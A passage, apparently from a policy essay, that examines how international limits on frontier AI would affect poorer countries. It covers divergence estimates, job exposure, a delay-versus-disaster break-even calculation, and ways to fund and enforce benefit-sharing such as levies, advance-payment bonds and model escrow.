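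The model leaves out unemployment and foreign ownership of companies, so it can't show AI profits flowing from Lagos to California. It also treats AI as a fairly modest boost to productivity, but the true effect could be far larger.

UNDP's *AI risks sparking a new era of divergence* (2025) says AI could raise annual growth in Asia and the Pacific by around 2 percentage points, which would make the region's economy about 22% larger after ten years. The gains in the IMF's high case are much smaller, at 3.0% for emerging Asia and 3.5% for China. The estimates therefore differ by much more than the IMF model predicts countries will diverge.

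UNDP still expects the gap between richer and poorer countries to widen. *The Next Great Divergence* (Schellekens, 2025) describes a capability gap, because richer countries can use AI better, and a vulnerability gap, because poorer countries have less protection from its disruptions. Its argument relies partly on the IMF's preparedness index, so the UNDP and IMF warnings are not independent evidence.

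UNCTAD, the UN's trade and development body, has better evidence on concentration than on future incomes. Its *Technology and Innovation Report 2025* projects that the AI market will grow from $189 billion in 2023 to $4.8 trillion in 2033. That forecast relies on online market research and measures sales, which are a weak guide to where the income will go. The same report finds that 100 companies carried out 40% of the world's business-funded research and development in 2022. About half of these companies had their headquarters in the United States and 13% in China. None had its headquarters in any other developing country.

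### Jobs, capital and cheap labour

UNCTAD gives two sets of estimates for the share of jobs that AI could automate or augment (help workers do without replacing them). The two sets use slightly different country groups.

| Share of jobs | Low-income | Middle-income or emerging | High-income or advanced |
|---|---|---|---|
| All AI: automation | 18% | 24% | 33% |
| All AI: augmentation | 8% | 16% | 27% |
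| Generative AI: automation | 0.4% | 1.8% | 5.5% |
| Generative AI: augmentation | 11.4% | 13.7% | 13.2% |

Automation threatens a larger share of jobs in rich countries on both measures. Roy (2026), in *AI could help developing countries reduce inequality*, reports a similar World Bank finding that jobs in high-income countries are more than three times as likely as jobs elsewhere to be exposed to automation by generative AI. The estimates differ for low-income countries, where they show AI in general threatening more jobs than it helps, but generative AI helping far more than it threatens.

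A country's average exposure to AI can be low even if AI threatens the jobs that matter most for catching up in income. Suppose a customer call costs $5 with a worker in Ohio, $1.50 with one in Manila and 20 cents with AI. The Philippines loses its advantage of $3.50 per call, even if most Filipinos work in jobs that AI barely affects. UNCTAD warns that labour-saving technologies could erode low-wage countries' advantage in the same way in other industries, including manufacturing.

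*Global Economic and Financial Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (Barhoumi, de Carvalho and colleagues, 2026) describes an IMF workshop where about 50 people discussed what would happen if AI could do a wide range of mental and manual work by the early 2030s. Participants expected robots to bring some manufacturing back to rich countries, and capital to leave countries that lack reliable power, clear rules and skilled workers. They also thought fewer people would migrate from poorer to richer countries for work, which would reduce the money migrants send home. These are informed opinions about a scenario, and nobody has yet measured such effects on a large scale.

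Higher interest rates could hurt poorer countries before any of this happens. If investors expect very rapid growth, they may demand a higher return on every loan, including loans to governments that gain little from AI. For a government with debt equal to 60% of national income and revenue equal to 15%, a one-percentage-point rise in its interest rate would eventually cost 4% of its revenue. Barhoumi and colleagues found little sign in interest rates that investors expected such growth soon.

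A limit on new models wouldn't bring back work that companies can already automate. It could give the Philippines more time to retrain workers and develop other exports before AI takes over the rest of the work. That is a good argument for slowing the development of frontier models, but not for denying Filipino companies the models their competitors use.

### If AI speeds up AI research

If AI does AI research, each system can help its developer build the next one. The leaders could then pull much further ahead than the IMF model allows for, even if no rule held other countries back.

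Progress keeps accelerating if AI gets better at research faster than the remaining discoveries get harder. Suppose, for illustration, that a developer needs 12 months to double its models' capability, and that each doubling doubles the speed of its research. If each doubling takes 1.5 times as much research as the last, the next one takes 12 × 1.5 ÷ 2 = 9 months, and the one after that takes less than 7. If each doubling instead takes 2.5 times as much research as the last, the next one takes 15 months and progress slows down.

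In the accelerating case, the capability gap grows even if the follower's lag stays constant. A follower three months behind is only a quarter of a doubling behind at first. After about three years, a doubling takes less than three months, so the same lag leaves the follower with models less than half as capable as the leader's. Even if open-weight models stayed three months behind the frontier, they could become much less useful to a bank whose attackers have the newest model.

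The main argument against a runaway lead is that research has bottlenecks. Barhoumi and colleagues note that an intelligence explosion is not inevitable, because returns to research may diminish and somebody has to check the results. Experiments also need chips and electricity. Followers could benefit from the acceleration too. So far they have stayed less than a year behind the leaders, but that is weak evidence of what would happen if AI did most of the research and the leaders stopped releasing their best models.

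A runaway lead in building AI also doesn't have to produce an equal lead in income. A clinic in Lilongwe still has to buy medicine and employ nurses, however capable the newest model is. If the leading company sold access cheaply, people in Malawi might become much better off even as the gap in building AI grew enormously. But cheap access would depend on the company's goodwill, or on competition from rivals that might no longer exist.

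This risk strengthens the case for a common ceiling but weakens the case for export controls that leave the leaders free to advance.

### Harm they did not cause

Limits on AI can also prevent harm to countries that don't build frontier AI. In 2016, hackers tried to steal nearly $1 billion from Bangladesh's central bank and took $81 million, without needing AI. The cyberattacks that led Ghana to restrict mobile payments in November 2026 may be an early example of the harm AI agents can do to a country that did not make them.

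How badly AI harms a country depends on its exposure and its ability to cope. Rich countries have more computer systems to attack and more office jobs to automate, but they also have more money to repair those systems and support workers. In 2024 the International Labour Organization estimated that fewer than 10% of people in low-income countries had any form of social protection, compared with more than 85% in high-income ones. Schellekens names Vietnam and the Philippines as countries where workers could lose their jobs while the government lacks the money to support them.

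AI could also help someone create a dangerous virus, and a weak health system can make an outbreak worse. During the West African Ebola epidemic of 2014 to 2016, Liberia lost about 8% of its doctors, nurses and midwives to the disease, leaving fewer of them to treat both Ebola patients and everyone else.

The World Health Organization estimated that 14.9 million more people than normal died during the COVID-19 pandemic in 2020 and 2021. Lower-middle-income countries had 53% of these excess deaths, somewhat more than their share of the world's population, but low-income countries had only 4%, less than half their share. Young populations probably protected the poorest countries, and poor death records make the estimate uncertain. So a country's income alone doesn't determine how many people would die in an AI-assisted pandemic.

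Evidence that AI itself already does more harm in poorer countries is thin. UNDP's *The Next Great Divergence* (2026) reports that 4.7% of women's jobs in one sample were highly exposed to AI automation, compared with 2.4% of men's. It also reports a fall of about 5% in employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in highly exposed occupations, but Schellekens notes that this result comes from American data. Both findings are about vulnerable groups of workers, and neither shows that poor countries fare worse than rich ones.

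### The case for African governments to take safety seriously

*Intelligent Cause Prioritisation?* argues that African governments should, in their own interest, treat AI safety as part of development. It distinguishes near-term harms, such as disinformation, surveillance and biased decisions, from structural ones, such as the concentration of power, the weakening of democratic control and AI systems that pursue goals harmful to people. Some near-term harms have already occurred. Altered audio clips and social media bots inflamed ethnic tensions during Kenya's 2022 election, and OpenAI reported attempts to use its tools to influence Ghana's presidential election.

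The essay examines 35 speeches and statements, as well as AI strategies from 13 African countries and the African Union. All 13 countries' strategies heavily emphasize development. The essay rates attention to safety as high in only two, Nigeria's and Morocco's, and low in six. These ratings are judgement calls, and a government can promise much more in a strategy than it does. Still, even the strategies that discuss safety at length largely omit structural risks.

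One reply is that safety is a luxury for countries with more urgent problems. The Nigerian businessman Tony Elumelu said in 2025 that Africa should not talk about AI while people there lack electricity. Ethiopia's prime minister, Abiy Ahmed, said in 2026, "Our slumber worries me more than AI".

The essay answers that the harms have already begun, and that choices about suppliers, infrastructure and standards will be hard to reverse later. It argues that technology companies help persuade governments that safety and opportunity conflict. It also cites African research finding that safety tests designed elsewhere don't transfer reliably to African conditions, so governments that leave testing to others may miss dangers in their own languages and public services.

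This argument strongly supports African safety research and regulation, but only partly supports limits on frontier AI. A treaty that capped training in California wouldn't prevent fake audio from a model that people in Nairobi can already download. Kenya could address much of that problem through its own laws and agreements with social media companies. It can't protect itself alone from a dangerous frontier system or a company with unprecedented power, so its interest in international limits depends mainly on how likely those dangers are.

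### What a delay would cost

Delay also harms people who live in poverty. The World Bank's *World Development Report 2026* (2026) says that development progress has slowed to its weakest pace in 75 years and that AI offers poorer countries a rare path to prosperity. According to IANS's *AI offers lifeline to developing economies by accelerating growth* (2026), the Bank thinks AI could let these countries achieve in a decade "what might otherwise take a century", if they quickly improve their electricity supply, connectivity, skills and institutions.

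However, the Bank's hopes rest largely on "small AI", low-cost tools that people adapt to local needs and use by text message or voice call. Developers can build many of these on existing models, so a cap on frontier training would delay only some of the benefits.

An illustrative comparison shows how a government might weigh delay against danger. Take a poor country of 20 million people. Suppose that more advanced AI would prevent 10,000 deaths there each year, which is generous given how little the clinic trials in Kenya and Nigeria found. Suppose also that an AI disaster would kill 1 million people there. A control saves more lives than it costs if it lowers the chance of the disaster by more than this amount:

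break-even reduction in risk = deaths from delay ÷ deaths in the disaster

| Assumption | Deaths from delay | Deaths in the disaster | Break-even reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| All benefits arrive two years late | 20,000 | 1,000,000 | 2 percentage points |
| Existing models provide three-quarters of the benefits meanwhile | 5,000 | 1,000,000 | 0.5 points |
| All benefits arrive ten years late | 100,000 | 1,000,000 | 10 points |
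| All benefits arrive two years late, but the disaster is smaller | 20,000 | 100,000 | 20 points |

The result depends mostly on how much the control is assumed to lower the risk. In the first row, where the delay leads to 20,000 deaths, lowering the risk by 0.1 points would save an expected 1,000 lives, and lowering it by 10 points would save 100,000. Nobody can estimate this reduction well, and informed people's guesses differ by at least that much. The size of the disaster matters too. If it killed everyone in the country, a reduction of 0.1 points would be enough to justify the two-year delay, which helps explain why people who fear extinction accept delays that others find cruel.

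A two-year pause lowers the risk only if researchers learn something useful about safety or governments build better defences during it. Otherwise the same danger returns when the pause ends, and the 20,000 people will have died for very little.

Poor and rich countries could also disagree about a control even if they agreed about the danger. Suppose a rich country of the same size would lose only 1,000 lives a year to the delay, because it already has good hospitals. A two-year delay would break even there if it lowered the risk by 0.2 points, compared with 2 points in the poor country. A treaty that imposed this delay and lowered the risk by 1 point would therefore save lives overall in the rich country but increase deaths overall in the poor one.

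## Sharing the benefits in exchange for accepting limits

If a treaty would save lives in a rich country but cause more deaths than it prevents in a poor one, the rich country could offer to pay for saving an equal number of lives there. In the last example, a two-year delay led to 20,000 deaths in a poor country of 20 million people, while the lower risk of disaster saved an expected 10,000 lives, leaving a net loss of 10,000. GiveWell, which compares charities, estimates that the best health programmes save a life for around $5,000. At that price, $50 million of extra malaria nets and vaccines would save another 10,000 people. A rich country of the same size could pay for this with a single contribution of $2.50 per person.

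So compensation can be affordable, but premise 4 includes a prediction that it won't arrive, or will be too small or too easy to withdraw. *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning and colleagues, 2025) describes several reasons for sharing AI's benefits. Some people want faster growth in poor countries, while others want those countries to be able to develop and regulate AI themselves. Leading states may also share to win allies, customers or support for their rules. The motive affects who gets help. A donor concerned mainly with poverty would probably start with a country like Malawi, while one looking for allies might start with India.

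### What leaders could share

Dennis and colleagues distinguish between sharing the resources for building AI, access to finished models, and money.

| What leaders share | Who gains first | Effect on self-reliance | Added security risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute, training and data | Developers and universities | Strong, if the chips and engineers stay in the country | High for large amounts of compute |
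| Access to models | People and firms with a connection and some skills | Weak for an API, stronger for open weights | Lower for an API, which the owner can monitor, than for open weights |
| Money from AI profits or taxes | Anyone the donor chooses, including people without electricity | Depends on what recipients buy | Low |

Governments could buy chips together, much as European states share the cost of particle physics at CERN, and lend time on them to applicants who meet agreed criteria. A donor could also pay developers' cloud bills. At $3 per chip per hour, $1 million would let 31 teams each use 64 chips for a week, enough to adapt a small model. Donors can adjust or withdraw cloud access, which Dennis and colleagues count as an advantage, but for recipients this is the main weakness of cloud computing.

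Compute is of little use to a country without engineers, and trained engineers often leave. In 2022, only about a fifth of the AI researchers who had trained in India reportedly stayed there. If graduates can't find jobs at home, a scholarship programme could end up training staff for companies in California.

The simplest way to widen access is to charge less in poorer countries, as Netflix does. In January 2025 no leading AI developer was doing this, but that August OpenAI launched a cheaper, more limited ChatGPT plan in India for 399 rupees (under $5) a month. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023) proposes a Frontier AI Collaborative, an international body that would buy or build AI systems for people whom companies neglect. The body might, for example, pay for a model that works well in the Kakwa language.

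Money is the most flexible benefit to share, because recipients can spend it on something they need more than AI. Under a windfall clause, an AI company promises in advance to give away part of its profits above a very high threshold. If the threshold were 1% of world output, or about $1.2 trillion a year, the clause would pay nothing today, because no company has ever earned close to that much. It would spread some of the wealth if one company became extraordinarily rich, but it wouldn't compensate a country that accepted a limit on AI in 2027.

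OpenAI once had a similar arrangement, which capped its investors' returns and promised anything above the cap to its non-profit parent. Dennis and colleagues reported that it planned to drop the cap to attract investors. It dropped the cap when it reorganised in October 2025, and left the non-profit with about a quarter of the shares.

A government can collect AI profits more reliably than a charity can. *When Do AI Gains Become Broadly Shareable?* (2025) argues that AI can fund broad transfers only if its gains are "visible, durable, and publicly claimable", either through taxes or public ownership of assets, as in Singapore and Abu Dhabi. Malawi can't tax a company in California, so it would need a treaty that gave it part of the tax revenue, or a stake in an international fund that owned shares in AI companies. Such a fund would tend to gain value as AI caused more disruption.

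### Sharing as part of a safety agreement

In *AI Benefit-Sharing Framework*, an Oxford paper, Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2025) combine redistributing economic gains and transferring technology with preventing the spread of dangerous capabilities. They want countries to get access to AI "under conditions of safety". *Sharing the AI Windfall* describes a more explicit bargain, Cullen O'Keefe's "Chips for Peace" proposal. A coalition, probably led by the US, would regulate AI at home and keep high-risk capabilities from spreading. It would offer other states benefits to offset the burden of regulation if they accepted the same commitments.

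What a country gives up in such a bargain depends on how the members define dangerous AI. A rule against AI that helps people make viruses would hardly affect a school or a farm advice service. Cybersecurity is harder, because a central bank and a criminal both want a model that can find flaws in payment software. One option is structured access, in which the bank uses the model through a monitored service that restricts what the model can do, and the bank never receives the weights. The bank would be safer from attackers, but the supplier could still cut off its access.

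### What donors have promised and paid

In a report to the General Assembly, the UN (2025) proposed a Global Fund for AI with an initial $1 billion to $3 billion to spend over two to four years. The fund would help countries with almost no AI capacity reach a basic level of skills, compute, data and models. If 40 countries shared $3 billion equally, each would get $75 million. That would help a lot with training officials and running open-weight models, but it is only 15% of the cost of the $500 million training run in an earlier example.

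The UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, set a $3 billion target for a global AI fund in February 2026, according to UN News (2026). Eastleigh Voice's *UN chief António Guterres calls for Global AI Fund*, which covers a meeting in Geneva, reports that in July he was still preparing his recommendations for the fund, though more than 20 countries had nominated centres for a UN network on AI skills. Global Issues' *From AI to 'killer robots'* (2026), on the same meeting, describes public funding for AI as "a rounding error".

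Plans for Africa involve larger sums. A summit on AI in Africa resolved in early 2025 to create a $60 billion fund, but the UN warned a few months later that several recent announcements had no clear source of money. *AfDB and UNDP Move AI 10 Billion Into Implementation* (Whitehead, 2026) reports that the African Development Bank and UNDP are starting to implement a joint programme called AI 10 Billion, beginning with five countries. They aim to "mobilise" the money, which in development finance usually means counting loans and private investment as well as grants.

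Rich governments have promised much less. Dennis and colleagues mention $100 million from an American partnership on access to AI and £80 million (about $100 million) for Africa from Britain, Canada, the United States, the Gates Foundation and African partners. Low-income and lower-middle-income countries have roughly 3.7 billion people, so the two pledges together come to about 5 cents per person.

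Figures for money actually paid are rare. The American export credit bank approved nearly $8 million between January 2020 and September 2023 to help other countries buy American AI. Export banks mostly lend money or guarantee loans, so even this money isn't a gift.

The Gates Foundation made one of the largest recent commitments in September 2026, when it pledged $1 billion to AI for health, education and small farmers, according to Pollard (2026), in *Gates Foundation launches coalition to build more representative language data sets*. It has also formed a coalition of 60 partners, including Anthropic, Google and the OpenAI Foundation. The partners want people to be able to use AI in their own language and voice, according to the Gates Foundation's *Global organizations announce five-year goal to help more than 3 billion people* (2026). A secretariat will track each partner's promises, but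 in September the partners were still working out how to govern the coalition. The foundation's chief executive, Mark Suzman, said the work would be worthwhile "even if AI was frozen right now", so a limit on frontier AI needn't hold up this kind of help.

China's offers are mostly in kind. The 5,000 training places are on courses and seminars, according to IntelliNews' *Xi positions China to challenge US grip on global AI rules*. China also promised 30 countries access to a weather-warning tool, Fortune (2026) reported in July. A farmer with a basic phone can act on a storm warning, and the tool doesn't give anyone a dangerous ability.

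Public computing schemes are mainly in rich countries. The United States, Britain and the European Union pay for chips for their own researchers. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Advancing safe and beneficial AI adoption in Global Majority countries* (2025) suggested that India use its national supercomputers to give partner countries compute credits and host models in many languages. Companies also build in poorer countries. Microsoft and the Emirati company G42 announced a $1 billion digital programme for Kenya in 2024, but this is largely a commercial investment.

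### What a 1% levy would raise

A small levy on the largest technology companies would raise far more than rich governments have pledged. Fortune's *Fears over $828 billion AI capex spending spree* (October 2026) puts planned capital spending for the year at about $220 billion for Amazon, up to $205 billion for Alphabet, about $170 billion for Microsoft and up to $145 billion for Meta. A 1% levy on the total of up to $740 billion would raise up to $7.4 billion, or about $2 for each person in low-income and lower-middle-income countries.

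Two dollars would pay for 200 answers a year from the one-cent farm advice service described earlier. The money could do more if it were pooled. *Legal Infrastructure for Inclusive Tech Development* (Effoduh, Eze and Ufot, 2024) cites an estimate that bringing electricity to everyone in Africa by 2030 would cost about $25 billion a year. The levy would cover 30% of that. It would also fill the UN's $3 billion fund in about five months.

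Whether the levy's $7.4 billion is enough depends on how much a control costs poorer countries. In the IMF scenario, halving their access to AI lowered their GDP by about 1% after ten years. A country of 20 million people with an average income of $1,175 would lose $235 million a year, while its share of the levy would be $40 million. If the levy went only to low-income countries, which have about 700 million people in total, the country would receive about $211 million. The levy could therefore nearly compensate the poorest countries for a control that harmful, but this would leave nothing for India, Kenya or Bangladesh.

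The levy would also raise less under the kind of treaty it was meant to pay for. Companies would probably build fewer data centres if a ceiling stopped them from training larger models. If their spending fell by half, the levy would raise only $3.7 billion. A fixed payment would be safer for recipients. Companies might also pass the cost of the levy on to their customers, some of whom live in poor countries.

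### Why leaders might stop paying

Leaders may have less reason to pay a latecomer once it has given up building AI. Suppose they pay a country $5 billion a year to stay out of frontier AI, and its restraint is worth $8 billion a year to them. At first, the country could start building again immediately if the payments stopped. Stopping them would save the leaders $5 billion a year but cost them $8 billion, so they keep paying.

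Ten years later, the country's best engineers have moved abroad, and it would need eight years to rebuild its programme. If the leaders stop paying now, they save $5 billion every year and lose nothing until the ninth year. At a discount rate of 10%, which makes a dollar next year worth about 91 cents today, the savings are worth $50 billion and the later losses about $37 billion, so the leaders gain by breaking their promise. If the country could rebuild in two years, the losses would be worth $66 billion, and the leaders would keep paying. In this example, the leaders gain by breaking their promise once rebuilding takes more than about five years.

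Malawi is in a weaker position because it has no frontier programme to give up or restart. The leaders may want its vote, its minerals or its help against chip smuggling, but India can offer more and can also threaten to build frontier systems. If sharing is purely a bargain, the countries with the most leverage will get the best terms, and the poorest will have to rely on goodwill. Foreign aid is a discouraging precedent, since only five of 31 OECD countries exceeded the UN's target of giving 0.7% of national income in 2023.

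### Making the promise harder to break

A treaty's wording can make it easier or harder to default on a promise to share benefits. The draft *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) would commit its members only to "collaborate in good-faith" on measures to distribute AI's benefits, so a government could pay nothing for ten years and still claim to be complying.

Payment in advance gives recipients much better protection, and vaccine bonds show how it can work. Governments made legally binding pledges to pay for vaccines over 10 to 20 years. The World Bank then sold bonds backed by these pledges and passed the proceeds straight to Gavi, which funds vaccines for poorer countries. In the first five years, this nearly doubled Gavi's funding. At 4% interest, a pledge of $100 million a year for ten years would raise about $811 million immediately. A government that stopped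 paying would default on investors as well as poor countries, and would find it harder to borrow.

The UN suggests similar bonds for AI. They are better suited to funding power lines and schools than chips, which would be obsolete long before the last payment. Paying in advance also creates a risk for the leaders that a country will take the money and build anyway, so they would probably want to pay in instalments after inspections.

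A treaty could also release a country from its limits if the payments stopped, much as the ozone treaty makes allowance for countries that don't get enough help. The threat of leaving the limits works only if the country can still build models above them, so it would need to keep its engineers in practice, for instance on training runs below the limits.

For countries that only use AI, escrow would be more practical. A neutral body would hold a copy of the model that a ministry relied on and let the ministry run it if the supplier cut off access without good reason. Software companies already use escrow for source code. The leaders would have to accept some security risk, which would be small for an older model and much larger for one that can find serious software flaws.

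Votes give recipients a say in how a fund spends its money. Recipient governments and affected communities have seats on the board of the Global Fund to Fight AIDS, Tuberculosis and Malaria, which has paid out more than $65 billion since 2002. The UN's plan for an AI fund would put representatives of beneficiaries on a steering committee with donors and UN agencies, but does not specify how many votes they would have.

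An automatic source of income would help more than a vote, which can't make a donor pay. Unitaid, a global health agency, has raised over $2.5 billion since 2006 from a charge on airline tickets. The UN suggests that technology platforms could donate 0.01% to 0.05% of the value of their transactions. Even at the higher rate, raising $3 billion would require $6 trillion of transactions, and the companies could stop donating at any time.

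If the limits expired every five years unless members renewed them, latecomers would regain leverage before each vote, and the leaders would have a strong reason to pay them. However, a limit might then lapse while the danger remained. Under current proposals, the help could end before the limits do. The UN suggests that its fund could be temporary, while the American-Chinese halt in the earlier draft treaty has no end date, so a country that accepted both could lose the help and still be bound by the limits.

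### Dependence, strategy and dangerous abilities

Sharing can leave a country more dependent. A ministry that builds its services on donated access has to accept any new conditions or lose the services. Dennis and colleagues also warn that leaders could restrict a technology that would have spread through ordinary trade, then offer to relax the restriction in exchange for concessions. The US diffusion rule came close to this by offering to double the chip quota of governments that aligned their policies with US policy.

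*The Politics of AI Benefit-Sharing* (Wiaterek and Snoeij, 2025) points out that earlier sharing schemes rarely changed the balance of power. In global health, poorer countries have provided genetic resources for research but usually failed to get the resulting products in return.

Donors can reduce this problem by giving things that are hard to take back, such as cash, open weights and power lines. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative also suggests patent pools, in which owners jointly license their techniques, as drug companies have done for some medicines. But leaders who want to keep control will probably prefer to offer an API.

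Some of this help may be unnecessary if prices keep falling and open-weight models keep spreading, a possibility Dennis and colleagues take seriously. But a treaty that restricts open release would make this much less likely, because it would block one of the main ways AI now reaches poorer countries without anyone's help.

Wiaterek and Snoeij also worry that sharing has become part of the rivalry between the United States and China. *Sharing the AI Windfall* treats securing the American lead as one of the good outcomes that sharing could help bring about. Staff at a clinic in Lilongwe may not care about the donor's motives if the system keeps working. Rivalry can even make a promise to share more reliable, because a donor that stopped paying might lose an ally to the other side. But this protection would weaken if the United States and China agreed to limit AI, which is when other countries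 would most need it.

Effoduh and colleagues object to offering help in exchange for accepting limits. They argue that closing the AI divide is a duty under the International Covenant on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights. On this view, Malawi should get help whether or not it accepts limits. The United States, which has the most AI compute, signed the covenant in 1977 but never ratified it, so it has no legal obligation under the covenant.

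Sharing could also spread the abilities a treaty was meant to contain. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) notes that policymakers might reasonably prefer to keep compute in countries whose governments can prevent its misuse or diversion. This would favour rich countries, which tend to have stronger governments, though the paper adds that some states in the Global South could also prevent such misuse or diversion. Dennis and colleagues also warn that technology which narrows the gap might encourage a country to join a race it would otherwise have stayed out of.

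Much of what would help the poorest countries, such as electricity, speech recordings and crop advice, carries little of this risk because it doesn't help anyone build a weapon. The conflict is sharper for large amounts of compute, which could train a dangerous model, and for the strongest open weights, which anyone could misuse. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2026) proposes AI development funds through the UN, the World Bank and regional banks, along with "controlled" flows of compute and algorithms across borders. The Congo could benefit greatly from the funds, and the controls would do it little harm. India would care more about who decided what could cross the border.
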